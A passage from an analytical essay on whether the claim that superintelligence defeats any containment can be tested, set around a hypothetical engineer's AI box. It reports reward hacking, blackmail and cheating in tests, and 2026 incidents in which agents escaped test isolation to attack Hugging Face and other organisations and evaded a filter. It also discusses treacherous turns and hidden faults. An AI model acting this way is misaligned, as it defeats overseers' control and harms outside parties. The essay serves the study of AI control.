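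A later retelling gives some idea of what the story depends on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video version simplified the plot and made Sable more like current AI systems. In the book, Sable has several abilities that the best current systems lack but might plausibly gain within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. Anyone can watch for that ability to appear. But if the story works as well without it, its absence doesn't count against the book. To be testable in this way, the book would have to specify which of Sable's abilities the story needs.

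Reviewers have mostly treated Sable as an illustration that doesn't prove the case. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and lists three questions the book doesn't settle, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Barnett and colleagues go further and object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and fiction instead of a theory that data could refute. They would accept evidence from earlier, weaker systems, so testing such a theory wouldn't require building a superintelligence first. In the comments on their essay, one reader answers that a logical argument about a future system is still an argument, even without experiments. Another offers to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, or against what they supposedly imply, which would require someone to write down what counts as losing.

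### Reasons to keep a story secret

Nielsen points out that the most direct way to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe is to describe in detail how it would happen, but that any progress on the details makes the catastrophe easier to cause. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb, for example, would be a very persuasive argument, but publishing them would be terrible. He once heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never explain convincingly how things will go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks people should be glad that the explanations are vague.

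This is a strong reason not to publish a recipe for a weapon, but a much weaker reason not to tell the engineer how to get past her own text channel, since she can fix it. Computer-security researchers often report a flaw privately to the owner and publish it only after it has been fixed.

Objectors also worry that people will fix the one example they hear about and think the problem is solved. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in a July 2002 email for keeping his games secret. The worry is justified if the stories are independent, because by the earlier arithmetic, blocking one of ten only reduces the chance that at least one works from 0.95 to 0.94. But if the stories share a step, blocking that step stops all ten, and the engineer is right to feel safer. When an objector keeps his stories to himself, nobody can find out whether they share a step.

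Telling her also creates a practical problem. Nielsen notes that a very convincing argument for a danger often leads people to prevent it. If the engineer closes the hole as soon as she reads the story, nobody will learn whether the attack would have worked. She can avoid this by keeping an unrepaired copy of the box for the test.

Nielsen's third difficulty is that no path to disaster that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. This partly helps the engineer, because she can hire people to try the story without waiting for a superintelligence. But the point doesn't hold for every story, because people can describe a system doing things no person can do, such as holding a thousand conversations at once and comparing what it learns from each.

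Secrecy also protects the claim from being tested, because nobody else can tell an objector who has a dangerous story from one who has none. In the same email, Yudkowsky added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if he had found words that would work on anybody. His later remark that there was no clever trick and the two games he later lost make this harder to believe.

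He could have kept the method from the public and still let somebody check it. His own list of variants includes one in which a third-party judge reads the chat and another in which the AI has to convince a whole committee. Hal Finney, a reader, suggested having people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firmly the gatekeeper had made up his mind.

### A fair commitment

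The colleague could agree to write only ten stories for the engineer's box. Otherwise, he could answer every failure with another story. He should choose the ten he thinks most likely to work, so that their failure is stronger evidence than the failure of ten random ones.

He should also mark every step that several stories share, give each step a probability, and say how the engineer can test it. Suppose he writes that all ten stories require the system to predict the reader's replies better than her close colleagues can. Before letting any system try to get out, the engineer can ask the system and the colleagues to predict the reader's replies to a hundred new messages. If the system predicts them no better than the colleagues do, it can't carry out any of the ten stories.

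They then need a judge whom both accept and who has no stake in the project. The colleague gives the judge the stories before the test. If he fears a leak, he can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can recover the stories from the code, but it will no longer match if he later changes a word. The judge decides which steps worked and reports this without publishing dangerous details. If a system gets out by a route that isn't on the list, the colleague was right that the box would fail, but he gets no credit for his stories.

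Finally, he should say beforehand how much probability he gives to routes that he can't describe, since strong uncontainability is a reason to give them some. Suppose he thinks that if all ten stories fail, there is still an even chance that a system will find some other way out. If the stories share a first step, his overall probability that the box fails is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5, or about 0.89. If that step then fails, his probability should fall to 0.5. He can keep his objection and still lower his estimate by an amount that he agreed to in advance.

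He might instead put the chance of an undescribed route at 0.95. His overall probability would then start at about 0.99 and fall only to 0.95 after all ten stories had failed. The stories were then never his reason for expecting the box to fail, and the engineer should ask him for the real one. If he says he expects a superintelligence to win just as he would expect a chess program to, he can still do what McCarthy did and bet on the result by a certain date.

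## What has the objection predicted in advance, and how did it fare?

If the engineer's colleague won't bet on her next test, she can still check how past predictions fared. Others have argued before him that a capable enough AI would get around any safety measure. If their reasoning is good, it should have helped someone make a correct prediction.

### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and a colleague of Popper's in London, thought that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one bad result, and that they are often right not to. He illustrated this with an invented story in which an astronomer uses Newton's laws to calculate a planet's path, and the planet strays from it. The astronomer supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Nobody finds one, so he supposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he supposes that a magnetic field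 disturbed the satellite's instruments, and still nobody concludes that Newton was wrong.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of extra assumptions that they change when results go against the programme. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only absorb facts that other people have already found. Newton's programme was progressive. In 1705, for example, Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and an observer spotted it on Christmas Day that year.

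In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the colleague's position is that an intelligent enough system gets around any measure. The protective belt is made up of his explanations for when a measure holds: the system was too weak, it was hiding something, or it had no reason to leave. Lakatos would let him keep all three, but would ask whether any of them had ever led to a prediction that came true.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend pointed out a well-known weakness in Lakatos's test. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover but set no deadline for its recovery, so the test can never establish that a programme should be abandoned.

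### Why a prediction usually counts for more

Bayes' rule doesn't depend on when someone thought of a hypothesis. If a result is more likely when a theory is true, it supports the theory, no matter when people learned of the result. Predictions matter because people are good at making a loose theory fit what they already know.

Suppose the engineer's box has failed in one of four places, and she hasn't yet checked which. Her colleague has a theory about AI that would pick the right place 80 per cent of the time if it were true. If it were worthless, he would be right 25 per cent of the time by luck. If he names the right place before she looks, that result is 3.2 times as likely on a true theory as on a worthless one, which would raise the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.76. If he waits until she has found the fault, he can probably derive its location from his theory wherever it was.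 He is about equally likely to manage this whether or not the theory is true, so its probability should stay close to 0.5.

When a theory's author can't adjust it to fit the facts, old facts can support it almost as strongly as new ones. In 1913 Niels Bohr's model of the atom accounted for colours in the light from hydrogen that Johann Balmer had described with a formula in 1885. Bohr calculated the constant in the formula from quantities that other physicists had already measured, so he couldn't tune it to get the right answer. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, argued that a known fact can count as new if nobody used it to build the theory.

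### Ngo's question

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned Yudkowsky about his record in an online conversation. They were discussing expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI good at solving new problems will work roughly like this. The circumvention objection gets much of its force from this idea, since such a system would plan around safety measures as it would any other obstacle.

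Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said that this doesn't happen a lot, because people have already made most of its predictions by common sense. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. People already knew that, but he argued that if evolution had not shaped our minds, we might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. He also cited the Moon landings as evidence, because human brains evolved for life on the savanna but turned out to be able to plan the trip.

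One of his examples was about circumvention. The theory predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops him from making it. This is usually true, but a tax lawyer could have predicted it without the theory. The argument made by the engineer's colleague also requires that such searches succeed, which the theory doesn't predict.

Ngo replied that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have, and that making predictions in advance is about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky objected that theories also differ in how well they account for the past, as long as people derive their consequences correctly. Ngo answered that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had done so.

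Ngo seems right about what outsiders should believe, because they can't inspect Yudkowsky's reasoning from the inside. But Yudkowsky also had a fair point when he said that natural selection and human beings are the only known examples of powerful general problem-solving, and that everyone has already seen what they did. People who refuse to theorise from these examples are still using an unstated theory about future AI.

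Later in the conversation, Ngo did get some forecasts from Yudkowsky, though none was about a safety measure. Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, but afterwards called this incautious and reduced it to a very tentative guess. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, so the first version has failed on any ordinary reading. He also said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that held impressively human conversations. xAI released one in 2025, but he gets only a little credit because he had offered this as science fiction.

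Yudkowsky judged other people's theories by much the same standard as Ngo did. In another conversation, the two discussed GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it".

### An engine that seems too efficient

Some readers who defended Yudkowsky compared his theory to thermodynamics. If an inventor shows a physicist an engine that seems to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency, she won't give up thermodynamics. She will look for a hidden source of energy. On this view, people who understand a deep theory should treat an apparent exception in the same way, as a sign that they have missed something about the case. (The limit covers only engines that run on heat, as another reader had to point out, so an engine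 can also beat it by not being a heat engine.)

Another reader objected that nothing could show the theory to be wrong if every exception is taken to mean that somebody overlooked something.

The best answer is that the search for a hidden source is itself a test. If the physicist takes the engine apart and finds no battery or fuel, she has a problem, and a few more such engines might change her mind. One defender gave an example from biology. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into substance B and back again, and the full loop uses energy. If evolution has made the bacterium avoid wasting energy, it shouldn't run both reactions at once. If it does, a biologist should be able to find a benefit, such as a quicker response to changes in its surroundings. The defender said finding none would count heavily against the theory. Lakatos would have approved, because the excuse comes with a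 new prediction.

The colleague can treat his own excuses this way, as the astronomers did with Uranus, but he can't be as confident as the physicist. Inventors have been failing to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, and we have no comparable record of attempts to contain a superintelligence. Yudkowsky accepted this more readily than some of his defenders did. He told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would have said it couldn't be done and there would have been no debate. Since it wasn't, he said, he was also on the lookout for a "miracle".

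Ngo explained afterwards that he had pressed for predictions because they would help him tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. He argued that nobody should trust an economic forecast based on the physics of fluids just because money "flows" and an economy can be "turbulent". Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test for an abstract idea. He said that nobody demands a prediction as proof of calculus, and that people instead ask how Newton knew that the planets move as his equations describe.

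That question is more useful to the engineer than Ngo's. She needs to know whether the system in her box behaves like something that searches for ways around obstacles, and she can find out by putting harmless ones in front of it. She can do this without deciding whether expected utility is a deep theory.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and two colleagues took Ngo's complaint much further in November 2025. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They begin by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they are not neutral observers. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it came closest to a standard statement of the case against them.

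They ask that a theory about how training shapes AI systems predict something about existing systems. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they write, "then it is functionally unfalsifiable". It is unfalsifiable only "functionally" because somebody might refute it one day, but too late to help anyone decide what to do.

Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the book's claim about motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange aims that nobody chose, and that a powerful enough system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their online supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour, which they say fit this theory of "alien drives", including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings, and rare ones, so they fit a theory of "human drives"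 better. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations that weren't in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would make such capable systems behave well, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along. If this account is accurate, it describes what Lakatos called degeneration.

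They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can only alter genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. So we can infer little about what training will produce from the odd tastes that evolution gave people. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest and predictably comes to condemn it too.

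Most of this has no bearing on the engineer's box, since a system with entirely human motives might want to get out, as prisoners do, and one with very strange motives might be happy to stay. But her colleague should also have to make predictions about earlier systems. If he has reasons to think that a superintelligence would get out of a good box, those reasons should also imply something about how today's best systems do against worse boxes.

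Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and that the ideas have to work the first time once it is. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to switch off but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to go through a period when they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while engineers watch what goes wrong and fix it. They say OpenAI made its models more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book replies with a story about dragons, in which it makes no difference how slowly the dragons grow up, because the adults will kill you anyway. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons would behave, because dragons don't exist.

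They are right about the dragons, but their evidence also doesn't reach the level in dispute. The repairs that worked on GPT-5 fixed faults that people could see, and a system that hid its faults would be a different problem. Their account of the years in between is more useful because it predicts that some real systems will get past some controls and that people will be able to recover.

### What the defenders replied

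S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. On the missing plots, S.K. says that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. This repeats the "not smart enough" reply, but S.K. adds a testable suggestion that AI systems may not try until they know they can escape or take over. If so, breakouts should be rare at first and start around the time systems become able to succeed.

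S.K. also says that even if AI had human drives, controlling it might be no easier than keeping the Germans from supporting the Nazis. On trial and error, S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company improves its system version by version. The company doesn't notice when one version develops its own aims, because nobody can read that version's reasoning. Like the story of Sable, the scenario illustrates how repeated repairs could fail but isn't evidence that they will.

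Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, found other weak points. One doubted that training gives people such fine control. This reader argued that gradient descent adjusts the whole network but follows a rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, and that developers choose its targets largely by intuition. Another pointed out that motives don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since even a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be alarming.

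Another reader of the essay questioned how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for predicting how AI systems misbehave. Researchers had already noticed in the 1990s that a system may find an unintended way to earn its reward. In a 1998 paper, a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. It earned rewards for moving closer but lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In 2004, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to shuffle back and forth along one straight piece of it. Both systems were very simple and earned rewards without doing what their designers wanted, so researchers could expect similar behaviour from later systems without a theory of superintelligence.

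Defenders also argue that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict in which minute. But the same theory also predicts that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next week. A theory that predicts an end point usually implies something about the path, so it is reasonable to ask defenders what their theory implies about it.

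A correct prediction is evidence only against people who expected something different. People who worried about AI often predicted that it would act as an agent, pursuing goals over many steps, and those who thought it would remain a passive tool were wrong. But Barnett and colleagues also expected capable agents, and they think safety measures will keep up. Because both sides predicted agents, their arrival can't settle this disagreement. Such shared predictions were the main difficulty in 2026.

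### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it described this finding in a technical report in August. METR, which investigated independently, reported that month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

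On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. Some of the tests took place as early as April. According to the Anadolu Agency, harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got around an internet filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions.

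None of these systems was a superintelligence. The engineer's colleague will say that this strengthens his case, because if these systems could get out, a superintelligence certainly could. That follows for these setups if nobody repairs them, but not for other measures, which may not have the same weaknesses.

There are two explanations for what happened. One is that capable systems defeat measures that would have held weaker ones. The other is that people set the measures up badly, so that almost anything that tried would have got through. Both predict a breach, so the breaches can't tell us which is right. These experiments could:

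| Experiment | If the system's ability was decisive | If the setup was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Put a weaker system in the same setup | It gets out much less often | It gets out about as often, if it tries |
| Repair the fault and test the same system again | It finds another way out | The repaired measure holds |
| Put a more capable system in the repaired setup | It gets out | The measure still holds |

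The UK AI Security Institute has done something close to the first experiment. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had put two OpenAI models through the same kind of simulation. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup was at least similar for both, so a bad setup alone doesn't easily explain why Astra did this more than four times as often. But Astra may have been more willing to attack as well as better at it, and because the safeguards were off, the simulation didn't test whether they would have held.

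Both explanations can also be true of the same breach, if somebody left a gap that only a capable system could find. The colleague might say that people will always leave gaps, and that this is what he meant all along. That is a claim about how carefully companies work, and better checking could prove it wrong.

### Who saw it coming?

Yudkowsky deserves some credit, because his example of the man and the regulation fits what METR found rather well. The agents were apparently trying to get something connected with their test, and they went outside the permitted limits to get it. But he did not say when this would happen or how capable the systems would be, and people who had read about the bicycle could have expected the same. S.K.'s suggestion also held up, because the breakouts came once systems were able to succeed at them.

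Barnett and colleagues' predictions fared about as well. They had named reward hacking, which means earning a reward in an unintended way, as in the bicycle example, among the most plausible future risks. An attack aimed at a test's scoring seems closely related. They had also said that systems would be able to resist control in some circumstances. Their remark about models becoming "dramatically more controllable" looks less accurate after a summer in which hundreds of agents attacked another company.

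The objection gets little credit as a prediction. The original version, from 2002, was about a mind above the human level persuading somebody to open a sealed box. Breaches by weaker systems in tests are compatible with that, but a summer without any would have been too. Anyone who had predicted in January that a leading company's test environment would fail against that year's best models would have been right, and would have been much more credible about next year's models.

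Isolation failed at OpenAI, and detection was slow. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. But OpenAI could still stop its systems. It announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August and stopped the affected training run in September. This fits the expectation that people could recover from early failures, though it is little evidence about whether they could stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

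We also know less about successes than about failures, because a test in which nothing gets out rarely makes the news. If the companies published how many tests they ran with each kind of isolation, and how many ended in a breach, the engineer could estimate how often a box like hers fails. Without those numbers, she can't tell whether three breaches came from ten badly built boxes or from ten thousand good ones.

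## If part of the objection cannot be tested, may it still guide decisions?

The engineer and her colleague can write down careful predictions, but they can't yet check what would happen to her box at levels of capability that no system has reached. Some critics think a claim that nobody can test should have no influence on what people do. They often cite Popper, but his view was much milder.

### What Popper's test was for

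In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) discusses when a theory counts as scientific, a question that had occupied him since 1919. He distinguished this from the questions of when a theory is true and when people should accept it. He knew that science often makes mistakes and that a pseudo-science may happen to be right.

Popper distrusted theories that could explain anything. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. The engineer might feel the same distrust when her colleague explains another quiet month by saying that the system wasn't smart enough.

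But Popper also thought that Adler and Freud had noticed important things, which might one day become part of a testable psychology. He also traced Newton's theory that the moon causes the tides to the astrologers' belief that the planets influence events on Earth. Galileo wrongly rejected the lunar theory, and Popper had no doubt that its connection with astrology put him off.

Popper insisted that an untestable theory can't claim the support of evidence as a scientific theory can. This is stricter than Bayes' rule, under which an escape can support a claim even if no failed escape could refute it. But people can still argue about an untestable theory. *Karl Popper's Conception of Metaphysics and its Problems* (2014) explains that they can ask whether it solves the problem it addresses, whether the solution is fruitful, and whether it contradicts what they already know. The claim that a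 superintelligence would get around any measure contradicts what we already know if "any" includes a wall that no usable signal can cross under the laws of physics. The claim can still be fruitful if it leads the engineer to look for channels she has overlooked.

### Häggström's two hypotheses

In 2017 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström described a careless use of Popper's swan example, which he called vulgopopperianism. A vulgopopperian uses some asymmetry between two rival hypotheses to put the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes. Until someone proves that one, he assumes the other is true.

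Häggström's own example was a pair of hypotheses about when people could build a superintelligence:

- H1: it is hard, and human technology won't manage it by 2100 except by extreme luck;
- H2: it is relatively easy, and human technology could manage it by 2100 if nothing holds up progress.

Two computer scientists in Gothenburg had argued against him by treating H2 like a claim about a black swan. They reasoned that anyone could refute H1 by building a superintelligence, and that people could assume H1 was true until then. They dismissed every argument for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility".

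Häggström replied that someone who favored H2 could argue the same way. If H2 is false, there must be a reason, such as a mathematical proof that nobody could find a design for a superintelligence without searching through an impossibly large number of candidates. Nobody has produced such a proof, so this second vulgopopperian takes H2 for granted and calls H1 a mere logical possibility. Häggström endorsed neither argument and thought people should ask for reasons on both sides and weigh them.

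The engineer and her colleague can make the same two mistakes about a system that scores 250 on their index, far above any that exists, by treating the lack of proof for the other's view as proof of their own. She might assume that her box would hold such a system because nobody has shown one getting out. He might assume that the box would fail because nobody has proved it unbeatable.

Both claims have support that doesn't depend on a test at 250, such as the physics of the walls for her claim and the fallibility of the reader for his. We can therefore treat the two claims evenly without giving each a probability of one half.

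### When the refutation is the disaster

The engineer claims that no system at 250 will get out, and her colleague claims that every such system will. Building one, putting it in the box and waiting could falsify either claim.

Refuting the engineer's claim could do more harm than refuting the colleague's. No harm is done if the colleague is wrong and the system stays in the box, but if the engineer is wrong, people find out because a superintelligence has got out. A sufficiency claim at this level can be refuted, so it counts as scientific by Popper's standard. That is a poor reason to rely on it, because the observation that refutes it may be the harm the measure was meant to prevent.

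Engineers usually deal with this by making the test smaller than the thing they fear. Physicists could explode one nuclear weapon in a desert and work out what hundreds would do to cities. The engineer can also make her tests safer by hiding a harmless word in the box instead of a real secret. But at 250 it matters little what she hides, because the danger is the system itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will get only one try with an AI strong enough to kill everyone. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, they say that expecting methods that worked on weaker systems to work on that one is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Some spacecraft defects show up only after launch, when nobody can reach the craft to repair it.

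The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that first attempts must fail. The first Soviet lander to reach Mars crashed in 1971, but NASA landed Viking 1 there in 1976 at its first attempt. By then NASA knew a good deal about Mars from probes that had flown past or orbited it. How useful the earlier tests are depends on how well people understand the difference between the two places.

Like Barnett and colleagues, Kraus questions whether there is a clean break between safe and dangerous systems. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sharp rise in ability past some threshold, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. He thinks such a jump is far from certain. Without one, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next safer, and correct their mistakes as they went.

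However small the steps are, one will be the first at which nobody could recover if the box failed. Small steps help because the system at that step is very similar to the one the engineer has just tested.

The reply to the one-try argument works only if behaviour changes gradually, as well as abilities. A treacherous turn would be a sudden change in behaviour even if abilities had risen smoothly. The reply also requires people to notice a failure and have time to repair it. It is therefore strong against the claim that earlier tests are worthless, but weaker if systems may be hiding something.

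### A proof instead of an experiment

A proof may still support a claim that nobody can test. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used the halting problem to prove that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people.

A short argument shows why the halting problem has no solution. Suppose a predictor could tell whether any program will ever stop. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. Either prediction would be wrong, so the predictor can't exist, and neither can the harm checker.

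Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, so containing it means containing every possible program. They acknowledge that engineers already prove things about software, for example in train scheduling, but they say these methods work only on restricted programs and inputs. A machine built to help with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as its input. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that containment is impossible, but in the abstract of the 2021 journal version they changed this to "total containment".

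*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a good example of a program that defeats a perfect checker. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program searches for an exception and opens a safe if it finds one, so it is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception, so nobody knows whether the program is harmless.

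An engineer who can't tell whether a program is safe can refuse to run it. CSER, the Cambridge centre that replied to the 2021 version of the argument, compares her to a mathematician, who can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also questions whether the argument applies to superintelligence, because designers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, and we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

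The engineer gives up some usefulness by being cautious. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never clears a harmful program must also reject some harmless ones. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, he found that this problem was rare among ordinary programs, though it is certain to arise with programs written to confuse the checker. The colleague can point out that a superintelligence would write exactly that kind, but the theorem shows only that a cautious checker will reject something harmless, not that anything harmful will get past it.

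Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose choosing a system that is easier to check. A plain neural network does a fixed amount of calculation and always stops, so in principle someone could check its answer to every possible input. In practice, there are too many inputs to check. An input of 300 bits, about 37 letters of text, can take more than 10⁹⁰ forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues prefer a filter that replaces any unacceptable answer with a harmless one, though they admit that defining "unacceptable" is the main difficulty. They also warn that stopping is no longer guaranteed when an agent calls the network repeatedly without a limit.

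A proof about a system may no longer hold after the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people may be able to certify a fixed system at one moment. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether the certificate will still hold after the system next changes itself. This too is a result about all possible systems. The engineer can forbid her system to rewrite itself, or check each new version before running it, though Gumbau Mezquita would say that a system under such limits is no longer fully general.

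Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes some of the mathematics. He argues that the theorem behind Alfonseca and colleagues' more general conclusions doesn't cover every trait of a machine, so deciding whether a machine is contained need not be logically impossible. He also believes that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. If so, the halting problem limits a superintelligence as well as the people trying to contain it, and neither could predict what every program will do.

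Alfonseca and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that nobody expects a phone app to set off a nuclear war. They say it isn't obvious that a superintelligence would be safe in this practical sense, and that computability theory can't settle whether it would be. So their theorem gives the colleague almost no reason to raise his estimate of the chance that this particular box will fail.

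### A decision with numbers

Suppose the engineer's employer wants to run a system somewhat above any level she has tested. Running it would earn $100 million, and an escape would cost $1,000 million. Going by her tests, the box alone has a 1 per cent chance of failing during the project. Adding a metal-lined room would reduce this to 0.5 per cent, and adding a second reader to 0.2 per cent. Each addition would cost $10 million.

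Her colleague thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her tests are no guide to a system this capable. Suppose he adds that in that case the box alone would fail half the time, and that either addition would reduce this to 40 per cent. Nobody can test these figures yet, but the employer can still use them. The expected cost of adding the second reader, in millions of dollars, is:

10 + (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.4) × 1,000 = 51.8

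The next table compares this choice with the others. In the last column, the colleague makes the stronger claim that every measure is certain to fail if the tests are no guide.

| Choice | Expected cost without the doubt | With the doubt, if additions help a little | With the doubt, if nothing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box alone | 10 | 59 | 109 |
| Box and metal-lined room | 15 | 54.5 | 114.5 |
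| Box and second reader | 12 | 51.8 | 111.8 |

Neither addition would be worthwhile without the doubt, but the moderate doubt is enough to justify both. An untestable doubt can therefore be a good reason to add a second measure.

The colleague's doubt doesn't help the employer choose between the second reader and the metal-lined room, though. The second reader is $2.7 million cheaper, and all of that difference comes from the engineer's tests. If the colleague raised his doubt from 10 to 30 per cent, the gap would shrink to $2.1 million, but the second reader would still be cheaper, because the doubt counts equally against both. Herley found the same problem with security advice that calls every precaution necessary.

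The doubt can rank the measures if it is more specific. Suppose the colleague suspects that a system at this level could turn its circuits into a radio. A metal-lined room would obstruct that, but a second reader wouldn't. If the room reduced the chance of failure in the doubtful case from 50 to 20 per cent and the reader left it at 50, the room would have an expected cost of 34.5 and the reader 61.8. This reverses the order, even though the colleague has only said what he is worried about and hasn't run a test.

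If the colleague insists that nothing would help, his doubt no longer gives a reason to add anything to the box, and the box alone is the cheapest of the three options. But its expected cost of $109 million is more than the $100 million the project would earn, so the employer should not run the system. With these figures, the project stops being worthwhile once the doubt exceeds about 9 per cent. The strong form of the objection can therefore be a reason to cancel a project, but only if the colleague commits to a probability and can give reasons for it.

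The size of the loss matters too. If an escape would cost a trillion dollars, the tested failure rate of 1 per cent means an expected cost of $10 billion, and the employer should cancel the project whatever it thinks of the colleague's doubt. If the loss has no limit, even the slightest possibility of an escape would justify forbidding everything, which is why Danaher wanted people to settle how possible something must be before it counts.

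### Who has to show what

Häggström's advice to treat rival hypotheses evenly is about what to believe. When people have to act, they can reasonably require stronger evidence for one hypothesis than for another, because a mistake in one direction may do more harm. A juror who thinks a defendant is probably guilty should still acquit him if there is reasonable doubt, since convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

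If the engineer proposes her box as *sufficient* for a system at 250, she should bear the burden of proof, because she is asking other people to stake their safety on it and they may not get a chance to correct her. It would be unfair to demand an experiment at 250, but she can offer other support. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened at CERN in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered by arguing that cosmic rays had been striking very dense stars with at least as much energy for billions of years, and the stars had survived. Häggström points out that nobody has produced a comparable argument about AI.

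The engineer may have a proof for the walls of her box, but she probably doesn't have one for the person reading the text. In that case she should claim less. She could claim only that the box is enough for systems up to 163, for eight hours at a time, and offer her test results. Her colleague would then have to explain what is wrong with the tests, since "you haven't proved it" would no longer be true in any useful sense.

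The engineer has less to prove if she proposes a measure as a *partial* help. Kraus's examples include tighter security around the files that make up an AI system, and cheap language models that constantly review what a more capable system writes and remembers. The engineer has to show that her second reader reduces escapes under stated conditions by enough to be worth the money. Saying that a superintelligence would get around the second reader doesn't refute her, because she never claimed that it would stop every superintelligence.

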